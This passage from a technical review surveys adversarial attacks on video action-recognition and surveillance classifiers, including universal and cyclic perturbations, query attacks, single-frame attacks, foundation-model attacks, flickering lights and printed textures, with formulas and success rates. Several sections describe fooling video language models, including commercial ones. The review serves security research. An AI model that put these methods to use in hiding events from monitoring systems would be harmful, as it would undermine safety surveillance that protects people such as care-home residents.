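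Li and colleagues acknowledge that wrong labels may clash with each other or with the scene, and suggest checking for both as a defence. For example, a baseball player labelled as applying make-up would stand out. An attacker has an advantage where the possible actions are few and similar, as in a care home.

### Why the clip boundaries matter

These results assume that the perturbation's first frame always falls on the first frame of a clip. On a live stream, the attacker doesn't know which frame starts a clip, so the whole perturbation may be shifted. Even if the first clip is aligned, a stride shorter than the clip misaligns others. With a stride of 8 frames, for example, the second clip receives the second half of the perturbation followed by the first half.

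Li and colleagues call the resulting drop in attack success the boundary effect. To study its cause, they computed perturbations for individual clips from the UCF-101 test videos with a standard iterative attack. They cut each video at 16 different starting points, so that the same frame appeared at every position from 1st to 16th in a clip. They then measured the correlation between the changes that the attack made to that frame at different positions, where 1 means the same pattern of changes and 0 means no relation.

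The attack changed the same frame quite differently depending on its position in the clip. When a frame was 5th in one clip and 9th in another, the average correlation between the two sets of changes was 0.39. Even moving a frame by one position reduced the correlation to between 0.32 and 0.47, and the lowest value for any pair of positions was 0.17.

The correlations do not fall smoothly with distance. Position 5 matches position 7 (0.42) and position 9 (0.39) better than it matches position 8 (0.34). C3D's pooling layers merge frames in pairs, so a frame that moves by an even number of positions keeps the same place in its pair. This may explain the pattern.

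The correlations are indirect evidence because they come from perturbations made for single clips, and two different perturbations can both fool a model. A more direct test is to shift the class-selective perturbation and count how often it still works. It hid 84.49% of the lipstick clips when aligned and an average of 68.26% across all 16 alignments. For one lipstick clip, it worked only at shifts of 0, 1, 2 and 15 frames. The perturbation repeats every 16 frames, so a shift of 15 puts it only one frame out of place.

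The stride determines how this affects an alarm. Suppose a robbery behaves like the lipstick clip, and the alarm uses the rule described earlier, which requires 20 "robbery" outputs among the last 30.

- At a stride of 16, every clip has the same shift. The attack works on all of them or none, depending on where the system happened to start.
- At a stride of 8, the clips alternate between two shifts that are 8 frames apart. For half of the possible starting frames, the attack changes every second output, leaving 15 correct ones and no alarm. For the other half it changes none.
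- At a stride of 4, the clips cycle through four shifts, and exactly one of them always works. The attack changes 7 or 8 outputs, at least 22 remain correct, and the alarm goes off.

A short stride would therefore protect the system against this version of the attack.

### A perturbation that works from any starting frame

Training on video clips cut at many different points does not solve the problem. The perturbation would still start at its first frame in every clip, so the generator would never learn from a perturbation split across two clips.

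Li and colleagues solved this by shifting the perturbation during training. If its frames are p₁ to p₁₆, a shift of one gives p₁₆, followed by p₁ through p₁₅. The new loss sums the two-term loss over all shifts, so the generator must produce a sequence that works from any starting point. In a presentation of the work, the researchers describe using a random shift.

The table gives averages over all 16 alignments for three target actions, one from UCF-101 and two hand gestures from Jester. "Fixed start" is the class-selective perturbation without the shifting, and "cyclic" is the version with it.

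| Action to hide | Version | Target clips mislabelled | Other clips still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying lipstick | No attack | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| Applying lipstick | Fixed start | 68.26% | 84.19% |
| Applying lipstick | Cyclic | 84% | 87.52% |
| Sliding hand right | No attack | 12.9% | 90.4% |
| Sliding hand right | Fixed start | 52.42% | 82.36% |
| Sliding hand right | Cyclic | 85.14% | 81.03% |
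| Shaking hand | No attack | 6.3% | 89.9% |
| Shaking hand | Fixed start | 57.78% | Unclear |
| Shaking hand | Cyclic | 79.03% | Unclear |

The cyclic version restores nearly all the success lost to misalignment. When the perturbation happens to be aligned, the cyclic version does slightly worse than the fixed-start version, which the generator learned for that case. For the gestures, the researchers raised λ to 1.5 for the fixed-start version so that both versions would preserve recognition of the other gestures about equally well.

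The target rates include clips that C3D would have mislabelled without the attack. The usual attack success rate leaves those clips out. If they all stayed mislabelled under attack, that rate would be about 83% for both lipstick and the sliding hand, and about 78% for the shaking hand.

The Jester label "sliding two fingers right" is similar to the sliding hand, so a small perturbation may be enough to change the label. The shaking hand has no similar label, and the researchers think this is why it was harder to hide. They also report that hiding the shaking hand caused more errors on the other gestures. Even when the attack hid the sliding hand, the error rate on the other gestures about doubled, from 9.6% to 19%. The attack was therefore less selective on gestures, which C3D has to distinguish by their movement, than on UCF-101.

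An average over clips does not give the share of events that an attacker could hide. Overlapping clips of the same fall look similar, so the attack may mislabel nearly all of them for some falls and hardly any for others. An alarm rule that combines many clips would then miss the first group of falls and catch the second. Researchers would have to run the attack on whole events, with the alarm rule in place, to find out how large each group is.

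### One image for every frame

The simplest version adds a single image to every frame. It works at any alignment, since shifting 16 identical frames changes nothing. It also takes less storage and bandwidth, and Li and colleagues suggest that an attacker could print the image on transparent film and stick it to the camera lens.

On the lipstick clips, the single image worked about as well as the cyclic version. The paper reports that 87.58% of the lipstick clips were mislabelled and 83.37% of other clips were still labelled correctly. These two figures are probably reversed, because the paper compares them with the cyclic version's results and quotes those in the wrong order.

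A fixed image can work on UCF-101 because appearance matters more there than movement. The cyclic perturbation for lipstick also changed little from frame to frame, while those for gestures changed much more. Even so, a fixed image hid 84.64% of the sliding-hand clips and left 80.04% of the other gesture clips correctly classified.

It did much worse on the shaking hand, hiding 70.92% of the target clips and leaving only 54.83% of the others correctly classified. That many side effects would make the attack nearly as conspicuous as the plain perturbation on UCF-101. The paper compares the 54.83% with 57.78% for the cyclic version, but it earlier gives 57.78% as the rate at which the fixed-start version hid the shaking hand. It is therefore unclear how often the other gestures were still classified correctly under the cyclic version.

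### Textures that work on unknown models

Li and colleagues needed full access to C3D. *Universal 3-Dimensional Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks on Video Recognition Systems* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes U3D, an attack that needs only a public model as a substitute and a few hundred public videos.

U3D generates its noise with two formulas from computer graphics, Perlin noise and Gabor noise, instead of setting each pixel separately. Both formulas produce smooth, natural-looking textures, and U3D extends them to time so that the texture changes gradually from frame to frame. Five numbers define the Perlin version, including its wavelengths across the image and over time, and three define the Gabor version.

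The attack uses particle swarm optimization to search for the best texture settings. It repeatedly adjusts many candidate settings, moving each towards its own best result so far and the best result of the whole group. A candidate scores well if its texture greatly changes the values inside the substitute model, layer by layer. Averaging the score over many videos and time shifts makes the texture universal and deals with the boundary effect. The attack targets the inner layers because different models tend to compute similar features there, so a texture that disrupts those features in one model may also disrupt them in another.

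In the main experiment, they tuned the textures on C3D with 500 videos from HMDB51, a set of short action clips, and changed no pixel by more than 8 steps out of 255. They then attacked models on UCF-101 and on UCF-Crime, a collection of 1,900 long surveillance videos. Success rates ranged from 80.4% to 93.4%. The results on I3D, a different network, are the real test of transfer:

| Noise added to the video | Success on I3D, UCF-101 | Success on I3D, UCF-Crime |
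|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| Gaussian random noise | 9.1% | 12.6% |
| U3D texture with random settings | 40.3% | 51.8% |
| Li and colleagues' cyclic perturbation | 54.4% | 45.8% |
| U3D, Perlin version | 80.4% | 87.1% |
| U3D, Gabor version | 82.9% | 90.2% |

Textures with random settings fooled I3D about half the time, so part of the success comes from the kind of noise rather than the search. The comparison with Li and colleagues is less clear. Xie and colleagues report that the cyclic perturbation succeeded on 80.2% of the UCF-101 videos with C3D. A class-selective perturbation should not affect most of those videos, so they probably used a version that targets every action. Still, the drop to 54.4% on I3D suggests that a perturbation fitted closely to C3D is much less effective on another model.

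U3D also worked with unknown starting points. When the researchers started the perturbation at ten different times in each video, success rates stayed between 80.2% and 93.0%. In a test on streamed video, adding the perturbation took 4 to 7 milliseconds per frame, or 14 to 17 including decoding and re-encoding. At 30 frames per second, a frame lasts 33 milliseconds, so the attack can keep up with a live camera. It succeeded in 44 of 50 trials on action classification and 49 of 50 on detecting unusual events.

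People rarely noticed the U3D textures. Xie and colleagues showed students pairs of videos and asked whether they could see a difference. The students reported a difference in 14 of 386 pairs with a U3D texture (3.6%) and in 7 of 354 identical pairs (2.0%). They noticed the cyclic perturbation in 304 of 356 pairs (85.4%), although Li and colleagues had described it as almost imperceptible. An operator has no clean copy for comparison, so these rates probably overstate how often someone would notice the perturbations on a live screen.

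U3D is more likely to be noticed from the labels, because it affects clips regardless of their class. At the rates measured on UCF-101, more than 800 of the 990 ordinary clips in the earlier example would have wrong labels. This is less of an obstacle for the attacker when the system outputs only a score for how unusual the scene is. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, a road accident produced three clear peaks in that score. U3D flattened them to almost zero, so an operator relying on the score would think the street was quiet.

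### A video attack built from still images

Kim, Son and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, went further and built their attack, BTC-UAP, using an image classifier and photographs instead of video models and videos. They used ResNet-101, a standard image network, and ten training images from each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large photo collection.

An image classifier does not measure motion, so BTC-UAP has to account for time through the loss. Neighbouring frames of normal video produce similar features inside an image network, and BTC-UAP tries to make those features differ. It adds different frames of the perturbation to the same photograph and treats the results as a short video. One part of the loss pushes the features of each altered photograph away from those of the original, and another pushes them away from those of the versions one and two frames before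 or after it. A video model then receives frames whose features change sharply from one to the next, even though a person sees little change in the picture.

The researchers tested a 32-frame perturbation that could change each pixel value by up to 16 steps out of 255, twice U3D's limit. On six models that classify Kinetics-400 videos, the average success rate was 79.31%, ranging from 66.97% to 93.49%. On the same six designs trained for UCF-101, it was 51.96%. The models were also more accurate on unaltered UCF-101 videos, averaging 90.4% against 71.4% for Kinetics-400, so their correct predictions may have been harder to overturn. If the success rates include videos that the models already got wrong, the rates for videos they originally got right are lower, at about 71% for Kinetics-400 and 47% for UCF-101.

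Universal perturbations made with one video model often did worse on others. One computed on a SlowFast network trained on UCF-101 fooled that network on 98.93% of videos, but TPN-101, a different design, on only 8.62%. An attacker with detailed knowledge of the wrong model can therefore do worse than one using a general method based on photographs.

BTC-UAP worked about as well when Kim and colleagues shifted it by one to eight frames relative to the clip boundaries. This fits its design, since the differences between neighbouring frames remain wherever the clip begins. Like U3D, however, it disrupts all actions, so it would produce many wrong labels that a monitor could detect.

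### The models are old

All these attacks targeted old classifiers. C3D dates from 2014 and I3D from 2017, and the networks that Kim and colleagues attacked appeared between 2018 and 2020. These results do not measure success rates against the transformers and vision-language models that developers now choose, which need separate tests.

There is reason to expect video language models to respond differently to such noise. *VidDoS* (2026) points out that these models sample only some of the frames and then pool the information, which dilutes noise spread thinly over the whole picture. *CAVALRY-V* (2025) used a trained generator, as Li and colleagues did, against video language models, and reports much smaller gains on two commercial models than on average.

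Some of the old networks are still in use, though. Dumitru and Spînu's 2026 surveillance system runs SlowFast, and BTC-UAP fooled two SlowFast models on 83.26% and 77.63% of the Kinetics-400 videos. The surveillance system's error rate under attack could be very different, because it has three categories of behaviour, while those models classified videos into 400 actions.

Frame sampling also breaks the sequence of the cyclic perturbation. The motion branch in Dumitru and Spînu's system samples roughly every second frame, so it would receive p₁, p₃, p₅ and so on, a sequence that Li and colleagues' generator never produced during training. An attacker who knew the sampling rate could train for it, but any dropped frames would break the sequence again. The single-image version avoids this because every frame carries the same perturbation.

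## Attacks by someone who cannot see inside the model

An attacker without the model's weights can query the model by sending it altered videos and using its outputs to work out which changes help. The attacker can instead develop the attack on a substitute model and rely on it transferring to the target, as U3D and BTC-UAP do. Querying can succeed on nearly every recorded video, but it is rarely practical against a live camera.

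### Estimating the gradient from the answers

*StyleFool* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) attacks video classifiers with natural evolution strategies. The attacker sees only the top label and its score. The attack software adds a small random pattern to the video and reads the score, then subtracts the same pattern from the original video and reads the score again. It does this with many patterns and averages them, weighting each by the difference between its two scores. The average approximates the gradient of the score, which the software uses to move the video a small step in the direction that helps the attack. It then repeats the process.

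The toy fall detector described earlier gives its unaltered input a "fall" score of 0.599. Suppose an attacker who doesn't know the weights tries the pattern (+0.01, +0.01, −0.01, +0.01). Adding it lowers the score to 0.589 and subtracting it raises the score to 0.608, so adding it helps the attacker. The pattern's first sign is still wrong, because the first value should go down, but averaging over more patterns corrects such errors. A few pairs of queries are enough for four input values. A C3D clip has 602,112 values, so the estimate of how to change each one is rough and the attack needs many more queries.

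An attacker can save queries by changing only the parts of the video that matter most. In *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two programs to find those parts. One picks frames and the other picks small patches within them. The attack blurs the patches, adds noise or imitates dead pixels until the label changes, then undoes unnecessary changes. The table compares the dead-pixel version with three earlier attacks on a SlowFast network trained on UCF-101. It presumably gives the size of the change in steps of the 0–255 pixel scale.

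| Attack | Mean change per pixel value | Average queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-BAD (2019) | 6.3 | 4,089 | 77% |
| Heuristic attack (2020) | 5.9 | 12,776 | 34% |
| AstFocus (2023) | 4.3 | 1,435 | 93% |
| Ramesh Babu and colleagues | 1.7 | 419 | 94% |

The comparison probably overstates the improvement. The averages cover only the test videos, but the two programs also learned from the target's scores on training videos. The average for the heuristic attack is above the experiment's limit of 10,000 queries, so it may come from a test under different conditions.

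### Why a live camera is hard to query

In a query attack, the attacker must repeatedly submit the same clip with small changes and read a score each time. This is possible on a public video service that screens uploads for violence or pornography, which is the case Cao and colleagues consider. The attacker owns the video, can alter it at leisure and can resubmit it until it passes. The main obstacle is the service's limit on queries. Cao and colleagues counted an attack as failed if it needed more than 300,000 queries.

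A closed camera system sends its outputs to a control room, so someone outside may learn only whether a guard turns up. They also cannot replay a fall or a fight with slightly different pixels. An attacker who has broken into the system and can read the scores still needs time. A C3D system with a stride of 8 produces 3.75 sets of scores per second, so 419 queries would take almost two minutes and 24,000 would take nearly two hours. Any test clip that sets off an alarm could also expose the attacker.

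A more practical plan is to obtain a copy of the same product, whose supplier is sometimes publicly known, as in the French trial. The attacker would query the copy in private to prepare a perturbation, then use it on the installed system. The perturbation would still have to transfer, because the two systems may differ in version, camera and settings.

### Changing only a few frames

Early work on attacks that change only a few frames assumed full access to the model. *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (Wei, Zhu and Su, 2018) attacked recurrent networks, which read frames in order and update a memory after each one. An altered first frame puts the memory in a wrong state, and the clean frames that follow may not correct it.

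On 40-frame UCF-101 videos, altering the first eight frames fooled the network every time, altering the first four fooled it on 91.8% of videos, and altering only the first fooled it on 59.7%. Altering fewer frames required stronger changes, and the measure of average change rose from 0.07 with all 40 frames altered to 1.93 with one. The effect can also wear off. In one example with eight altered frames, the network labeled the last four frames of the video correctly again.

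Wei and colleagues also tested a model without memory that averaged over the frames. Perturbations computed on recurrent networks, this time covering half the frames, fooled it on 67% to 77% of videos. They fooled other recurrent networks on 82% to 97%, so averaging made the attack less successful but did not stop it.

Averaging dilutes one bad frame only if each frame's contribution is limited. Suppose the correct action leads a wrong one by 2 points in each of 16 frames. If an attack changes the lead in one frame to −32, the average lead becomes (15 × 2 − 32)/16, or about −0.1, and the wrong action wins. This can happen because values inside a network often have no fixed limit. If the values averaged are final scores between 0 and 1, a lead of 0.8 in 15 frames and the worst possible lead of −1 in the other still give an average lead of 0.69. Layers that keep only the largest value offer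 less protection than averaging, since a single extreme value becomes the output.

Network design can also give some frames much more influence than others. In *Just One Moment*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020) altered one frame at a time in 4,000 Kinetics-400 videos, again with full access to the models.

- In I3D, the first two layers together reduce 32 frames to 8 sets of features. The first layer's filters cover five frames but rely mostly on the fifth. As a result, frames 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31 were far more vulnerable than the rest.
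- In SlowFast, the motion branch takes all 32 frames and the appearance branch takes every fourth. The weak frames were 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 29, which are exactly the ones that enter both branches.
- A third network, ir-CSN, treats frames evenly in its first layers and was vulnerable at every position.

The table gives the share of videos that each model misclassified when the attack changed only its weakest frame.

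| Largest change, out of 255 | I3D | SlowFast | ir-CSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 73% | 60% |
| 4 | 95% | 90% | 79% |
| 8 | 99% | 96% | 91% |
| 16 | 100% | 98% | 97% |

*Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (2021) reports a similar result for I3D, where attacks that added noise to one frame and slightly warped it succeeded 99.5% to 100% of the time.

At 30 frames per second, the altered frame is on screen for 33 milliseconds. Hwang and colleagues showed 15 people the original and altered videos one after the other. The viewers reported a difference less often than they did for pairs of identical videos.

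An attacker may be able to find the weak frames without gradients. The researchers also found them by adding random noise to one frame at a time, and 100 clips were enough to identify the weakest. This method requires only the labels the model outputs, so someone with a copy of the product could use it.

For live video, Hwang and colleagues computed a universal version of the attack. The weak frames in I3D and SlowFast recur every four frames, so the attack alters four frames in every 32, for example the 1st, 10th, 19th and 24th. Wherever the clip begins, one of these falls on a weak frame. A perturbation computed from 1,000 videos fooled both models more than 70% of the time. People might notice its changes of 32 to 64 steps, which are well above the 16 that the viewers had failed to notice.

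Dumitru and Spînu's surveillance system skips nearly half of the camera's frames when it samples video for SlowFast, so an altered frame might never reach the network.

Attacks are harder to transfer if the target prepares its video differently. *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers* (Inkawhich et al., 2018) tests attacks on systems that classify optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves from one frame to the next. With full access to the system, the strongest attack altered only one frame out of 11 in more than 40% of its successes.

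They then tried perturbations of all 11 frames on systems that compute the flow with other algorithms. The smallest change they tested cut accuracy from 74.0% to 25.7% on the known system, but only from 69.6% to 65.3% and from 68.9% to 68.3% on the two unknown ones. With changes seven times as large, accuracy on the unknown systems fell below 30%. An attacker with a poor substitute can therefore still succeed, but only with a more visible perturbation.

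### Changing the style or the features

StyleFool recolours the whole video before it makes any small changes. It compares the three main colours of the first frame with those of many other images, picks the closest match, and redraws every frame in that image's style, with a penalty for flicker between frames. A person still sees the same action in slightly different colours, but the classifier's scores may already have moved towards another label. The query method described above then completes the attack with further changes of at most 5% of the brightness range (about 13 steps out of 255), a limit that does not apply to the recolouring.

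Cao and colleagues tested the attack against C3D and I3D on 100 videos each from UCF-101 and HMDB51, and it succeeded on all of them. When any wrong label counted as success, the attack needed about 1,500 to 6,600 queries on average, depending on the model and dataset. Half of the videos were misclassified after the recolouring alone and needed no search.

Forcing a chosen wrong label took 24,000 to 65,000 queries. To do this, the software takes the style image from a video of the chosen action, then gradually turns that video into the recoloured one while the model keeps giving it the chosen label. Cao and colleagues argue that their method could also produce universal perturbations for live video, but in their experiments they attacked each recorded video separately.

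*FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that does not query the model it attacks. The attacker takes any video, finds the frame with the most movement and runs it through a public classifier such as C3D to compute a feature map, an image of the outlines and textures that most influenced the classifier. The attacker then adds a faint copy of the map to every frame of the video to be disguised, so the attacked model receives traces of a different scene along with the real one.

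The success rate was 70% to 74% when the feature map came from the model under attack. It was 64% to 68% when the map came from C3D and the target was I3D, or the reverse, which is the better measure for an outsider. The published image-quality scores correspond to a typical change of about 8 to 10 steps out of 255. That is more than in U3D, where no pixel could change by more than 8 steps.

Tang and colleagues also tested two video language models on 60 clips of violence, crime or pornography. After the attack, VideoLLaMA2 missed the harmful content in 46 clips, and ShareGPT4Video missed it in 43. These counts may include clips that the models miss even without an attack.

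FeatureFool suits a live stream better than StyleFool because the attacker can prepare the map in advance, and the map, like Li and colleagues' single image, does not depend on the clip boundaries or on which frames the system samples. But like U3D, FeatureFool also disrupts the recognition of actions the attacker isn't targeting.

### One public model behind many systems

Many developers build on a video foundation model, a network that someone else trained on a very large dataset and released to the public. The model turns each stretch of video into features, lists of numbers that describe the content. The developer adds layers that turn these features into labels. Some developers leave the foundation model fixed, and others fine-tune it, adjusting its weights for their own task.

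*From Pretrain to Pain* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on video systems built on a public foundation model, using only that model. If the developer left the foundation model unchanged, the attacker has an exact copy of the part that processes the video first. A perturbation that corrupts its features also corrupts the input to every later layer, whatever the task. The attacker needs no queries, no training data and no knowledge of what the system is for. Fine-tuning the foundation model offers some protection, because the perturbations that work best on the public version are then not quite the ones that work best on the target.

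The attack, called TVA, changes no pixel value by more than 8 steps out of 255 and tries to increase the sum of three losses. The first is the difference between the original and the altered features. The second, a contrastive loss, grows as it becomes harder to match the features of an altered frame with those of its own original rather than with another frame's. The third is the temporal consistency loss:

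L = 1/(T − 1) × Σ (1 − cos(zₜ, zₜ₊₁))

Here T is the number of frames, zₜ is the list of features for altered frame t, and the sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring frames. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Like BTC-UAP, the attack is designed to make the features of neighbouring frames differ. These features are normally similar, so the loss starts near 0. For three frames with cosines of 0.95 and 0.91, it is 0.07. If the attack lowers the cosines to 0.5 and 0.3, the loss rises to 0.6.

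Lu and colleagues computed the perturbations on the public model VideoMAE and tested them on four systems for temporal action detection. These systems must name each action in a long video and find when it starts and ends, which is close to what a surveillance system does. The scores are mean average precision on THUMOS14, a standard dataset, where 100% is perfect.

| System | Foundation model | No attack | Strongest earlier attack | TVA |
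|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActionFormer | Fixed | 50.40% | 3.55% | 0.79% |
| TriDet | Fixed | 49.85% | 3.40% | 0.40% |
| DyFaDet | Fixed | 49.85% | 4.60% | 0.45% |
| AdaTAD | Fine-tuned | 53.17% | 14.17% | 3.05% |

The three systems with a fixed foundation model stopped working almost completely. Fine-tuning gave AdaTAD some protection against the earlier attack but little against TVA. On a second dataset, Charades, AdaTAD's score fell from 36.05% to 5.71%.

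The temporal consistency loss, which disrupts the continuity between frames, contributed much less to these results than the contrastive loss, which makes each frame's features hard to recognize. In one variant of the attack, the average score of the four systems was 9.93% with the first loss alone. Adding the temporal loss lowered it to 9.07%, while adding the contrastive loss instead lowered it to 1.42%. With all three losses, it was 1.23%.

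The same weakness affects video language models. Video-LLaVA answers questions about videos and relies on LanguageBind, a public video encoder. Perturbations computed on LanguageBind changed 42.10% of Video-LLaVA's correct answers to wrong ones, averaged over the 20 tasks of the MVBench test. The rate was 79.01% for questions about fine-grained actions and 20.00% for questions about changes of state. On the action recognition questions of another test, SEEDBench, it was 71.88%. The SEEDBench rate comes from at most 100 videos, so it is less precise than two decimal places would imply.

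Lu and colleagues also attacked two commercial models with perturbations computed on SigLIP, a public image encoder. At 16 steps out of 255, twice the usual limit, the attack changed 48.8% of correct action recognition answers from Gemini-2.0-flash and 33.3% of those from GPT5-mini. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, which need their own tests, but the result suggests that keeping a model closed does not prevent attacks from transferring to it.

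TVA computes a separate perturbation for each video, so the attacker must have the footage first. The action detection tests used only four gradient steps, which by Li and colleagues' formula would require 120 gradient computations per second of live video, compared with 600 for a 20-step attack. Fast hardware might do 120 per second with a small model, but the attacker still wouldn't know where each clip starts and ends.

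### Body joints instead of pixels

Some systems first estimate where a person's joints are and then classify the movement of the skeleton, which makes them less sensitive to lighting and camera angle. The data are also much smaller, with only 69 numbers per frame for a skeleton with 23 joints, so an attacker has fewer places to hide a change. Random-looking changes to the joints make the skeleton tremble or its bones change length, and people are good at noticing unnatural movement.

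*Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic motion of a requested type. At each step, the attack adds noise to the original motion and to the altered copy. The diffusion model then removes a little of the noise from the original under its true label, and from the copy under a randomly chosen wrong label. The attack uses the difference between the two results to decide how to change the copy. Because the diffusion model learned from real movement, the changes tend to stay smooth.

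The attack never uses the target's gradient. In the main tests, it checked the target's label after every step and stopped at the first wrong label or after 2,000 steps. It fooled all four classifiers every time on 100STYLE, a motion-capture dataset. On HDM05, which has 65 actions, it succeeded on an average of 99.82% of motions. An attack took 1.72 seconds on average, at 0.07 seconds per step, which works out to roughly 25 queries.

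In a stricter test on 100STYLE, the attack could not query the target model until it had finished. It still succeeded 97.49% of the time, compared with 42% to 65% for five other attacks that relied on transfer from substitute classifiers. But the altered motions were less natural than in the main test, with a statistical distance from real motion about twice as large.

Two features of the study make these rates less alarming for a fall detector. The labels in 100STYLE are styles of movement, which may be easier to confuse than falling and walking. The attack also pushes the motion towards another label, so some altered motions may actually resemble that movement. When Chang and colleagues asked volunteers which motions looked attacked, the volunteers picked the ones from Chang's attack least often. That test measures whether a motion looks natural, but not whether a person would still give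 it its original label.

The attacker also needs unusual access. Chang and colleagues change the joint positions directly, so on a live system the attacker would have to alter the data passing from the software that finds the joints to the software that classifies them. Someone who can alter only the camera's picture would first have to make the joint-finding software output the specific wrong positions required for the attack in each frame.

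## Attacks through the scene, the network and the training data

An attacker can change what the camera films without tampering with the video feed. Someone who can tamper with the feed may only need to replay or delay the video, without perturbing it. A contractor who helps train the classifier can build in an error before the system is installed.

### A flickering light

*Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) shows that changing a room's lighting can make a classifier report the wrong action. The attacker needs full knowledge of the model and control of a lamp that lights the scene, but no access to the camera or the network.

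Because a lamp cannot change individual pixels, the attack adds the same amounts of red, green and blue to every pixel in a frame and varies those amounts from frame to frame. I3D, the main target, takes 90 frames as input, so the attacker chooses only 270 numbers, compared with 13.5 million if the attack could change every pixel separately.

To make the flicker less visible, the researchers added two penalties to the loss. If δ is the amount added to one colour in one frame, the penalties are:

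- thickness: the average of δ²
- roughness: the average of (change in δ since the last frame)² plus the average of (change in that change)²

The first keeps the light close to its normal level, and the second discourages rapid flicker and sudden jumps. A light that alternates between 2% brighter and 2% darker on every frame differs from normal by 2% on average and changes by 4% per frame. A light that stays 4% brighter for 15 frames and then 4% darker for the next 15 differs from normal by 4%, but changes by only about 0.5% per frame on average. In one of the researchers' examples, a person juggling, the smoother flicker was harder to notice even though its average offset was 7.45% of the brightness range, compared with 2.97% for the rougher one.

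The table gives results for I3D on Kinetics-400 videos. The researchers left out videos that the model already misclassified, so their "fooling ratio" is the attack success rate.

| Flicker computed for | Success rate | Average offset | Average change per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| One video | 100% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| One action | 90.2% | 13.0% | 10.6% |
| Any video, synchronized | 93.0% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
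| Any video, any starting frame | 83.1% | 18.0% | 14.0% |

The last version has to work without synchronization, so Pony and colleagues shifted the flicker by a random number of frames during training, much as Li and colleagues did with their noise pattern. Its success rate is about ten percentage points lower. The average offset of 18% is about 46 steps out of 255, compared with the limit of 8 in U3D, and Pony and colleagues acknowledge that people can see the flicker.

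Some of the success comes from strong flickering alone. With offsets of up to 20% of the range, random flicker fooled I3D on 32% to 48% of videos, compared with 93.0% for the synchronized universal version. With a limit of 5%, the universal version fooled it on only 26.2%. In tests among three other networks at the 20% limit, a flicker computed on one network fooled another on 56% to 75% of videos, 12 to 17 percentage points more than the best random flicker.

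For the real-room test, they put a colour-changing LED bulb in a room with a 25-frame-per-second camera and ran I3D on the live video twice a second. They set the bulb to about half its maximum brightness, so it could get brighter or darker, and corrected for differences between the bulb's colours and the camera's. In one demonstration, they filmed a similar scene beforehand and computed a flicker for it. When the bulb began to flicker, the score for "ironing" fell and "drawing" became the top label. The change took a few seconds to appear, because I3D's 90-frame input covers 3.6 seconds at this rate. A second demonstration used a universal flicker, with no prior knowledge of the scene.

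Pony and colleagues published videos and a plot of the scores, but no success rate for the test in the room. The test shows that the attack can work through a real lamp and camera, but not how often. Daylight or other lamps would probably weaken it, since the bulb would supply less of the light. An attacker who doesn't know when a fall will happen would also have to leave the light flickering for hours. Staff might think the bulb was faulty, and they would probably replace it, which would end the attack.

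### One printed texture seen from many angles

A printed pattern is less noticeable than flickering room lights, but it covers only a small part of the picture, and its position and shape change as the object or camera moves. *Across Viewpoints and Time* (Xia, Ding et al., 2026) presents TARA, an attack designed for these conditions. The attacker needs the model's weights to design the pattern, but then only has to stick it on an object in view and does not control how the object or camera moves afterwards.

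The researchers marked a flat surface in each of several hundred videos and tracked it from frame to frame. For every frame they computed a homography, a formula that maps a flat pattern to its place in the picture with the right size, tilt and perspective. They also marked which parts of the surface a hand or another object hid. This let them insert any texture into the footage as if it had been on the surface during filming.

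Training one texture on all these videos is difficult because a change that helps in one video often hurts in another. TARA first looks for a texture that moves the model's features for different videos towards each other and away from their originals. For a pair of videos, it lowers this loss:

log(1 + e^((a − b)/τ))

Here, a is the similarity between the first video's features with and without the texture, b is the similarity between the two videos' features when both contain the texture, and τ is 0.1. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.4, the loss is 5.01. If the texture changes these to 0.5 and 0.8, the loss falls to 0.05. In the second stage, TARA adjusts the texture to lower the score of each video's correct label, giving more weight to videos where less of the texture is visible.

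The texture is a disc with a radius of 24 pixels, which would cover just under 3% of a 256-by-256 frame. The table gives attack success rates on Something-Something V2 videos that the researchers had not used to design the texture. The middle column shows results for an older method that trains a patch under many changes of view. The researchers gave this method the same tracked surfaces as TARA.

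| Model | Plain black disc | Older patch method | TARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 5.6% | 30.6% | 34.7% |
| VideoMAE | 10.8% | 16.9% | 17.7% |
| InternVideo2 | 2.9% | 13.2% | 25.7% |
| Average | 6.4% | 20.2% | 26.0% |

Results differed widely between models. On VideoMAE, the texture did only about 7 percentage points better than a black disc. The researchers also tested models that predict a person's next action in kitchen videos. On these, the texture averaged 41.1% and the black disc 4.4%. V-JEPA 2.1 was much easier to fool on this task than the older V-JEPA 2 (67.1% against 26.1%), so newer models are not necessarily safer.

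Xia and colleagues then printed the texture, attached it to real objects and filmed people using them. On V-JEPA 2, the attack succeeded on 28.2% of videos for recognizing the current action and 32.1% for predicting the next one, compared with 23.1% and 28.6% for the older method. The differences may amount to only two videos for recognition (11 versus 9 out of 39) and one for prediction (9 versus 8 out of 28), although larger samples could give the same percentages.

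### Why physical attacks succeed less often

Digital attacks with full access to a model often succeed more than 90% of the time. The TARA attack succeeded far less often, but the results suggest that printing and filming the texture caused little of the difference. When the researchers inserted the texture digitally into their real-world recordings, the success rates on V-JEPA 2 were 25.8% and 32.4%, almost the same as for the printed version.

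The comparison is not exact because, for the printed test, the researchers compared each video with a separate recording of the same action in which a white disc replaced the texture. The two performances could get different labels for reasons unrelated to the texture, which would inflate the printed rate. Even so, most of the loss seems to come before printing, from the restrictions on what the attacker can change.

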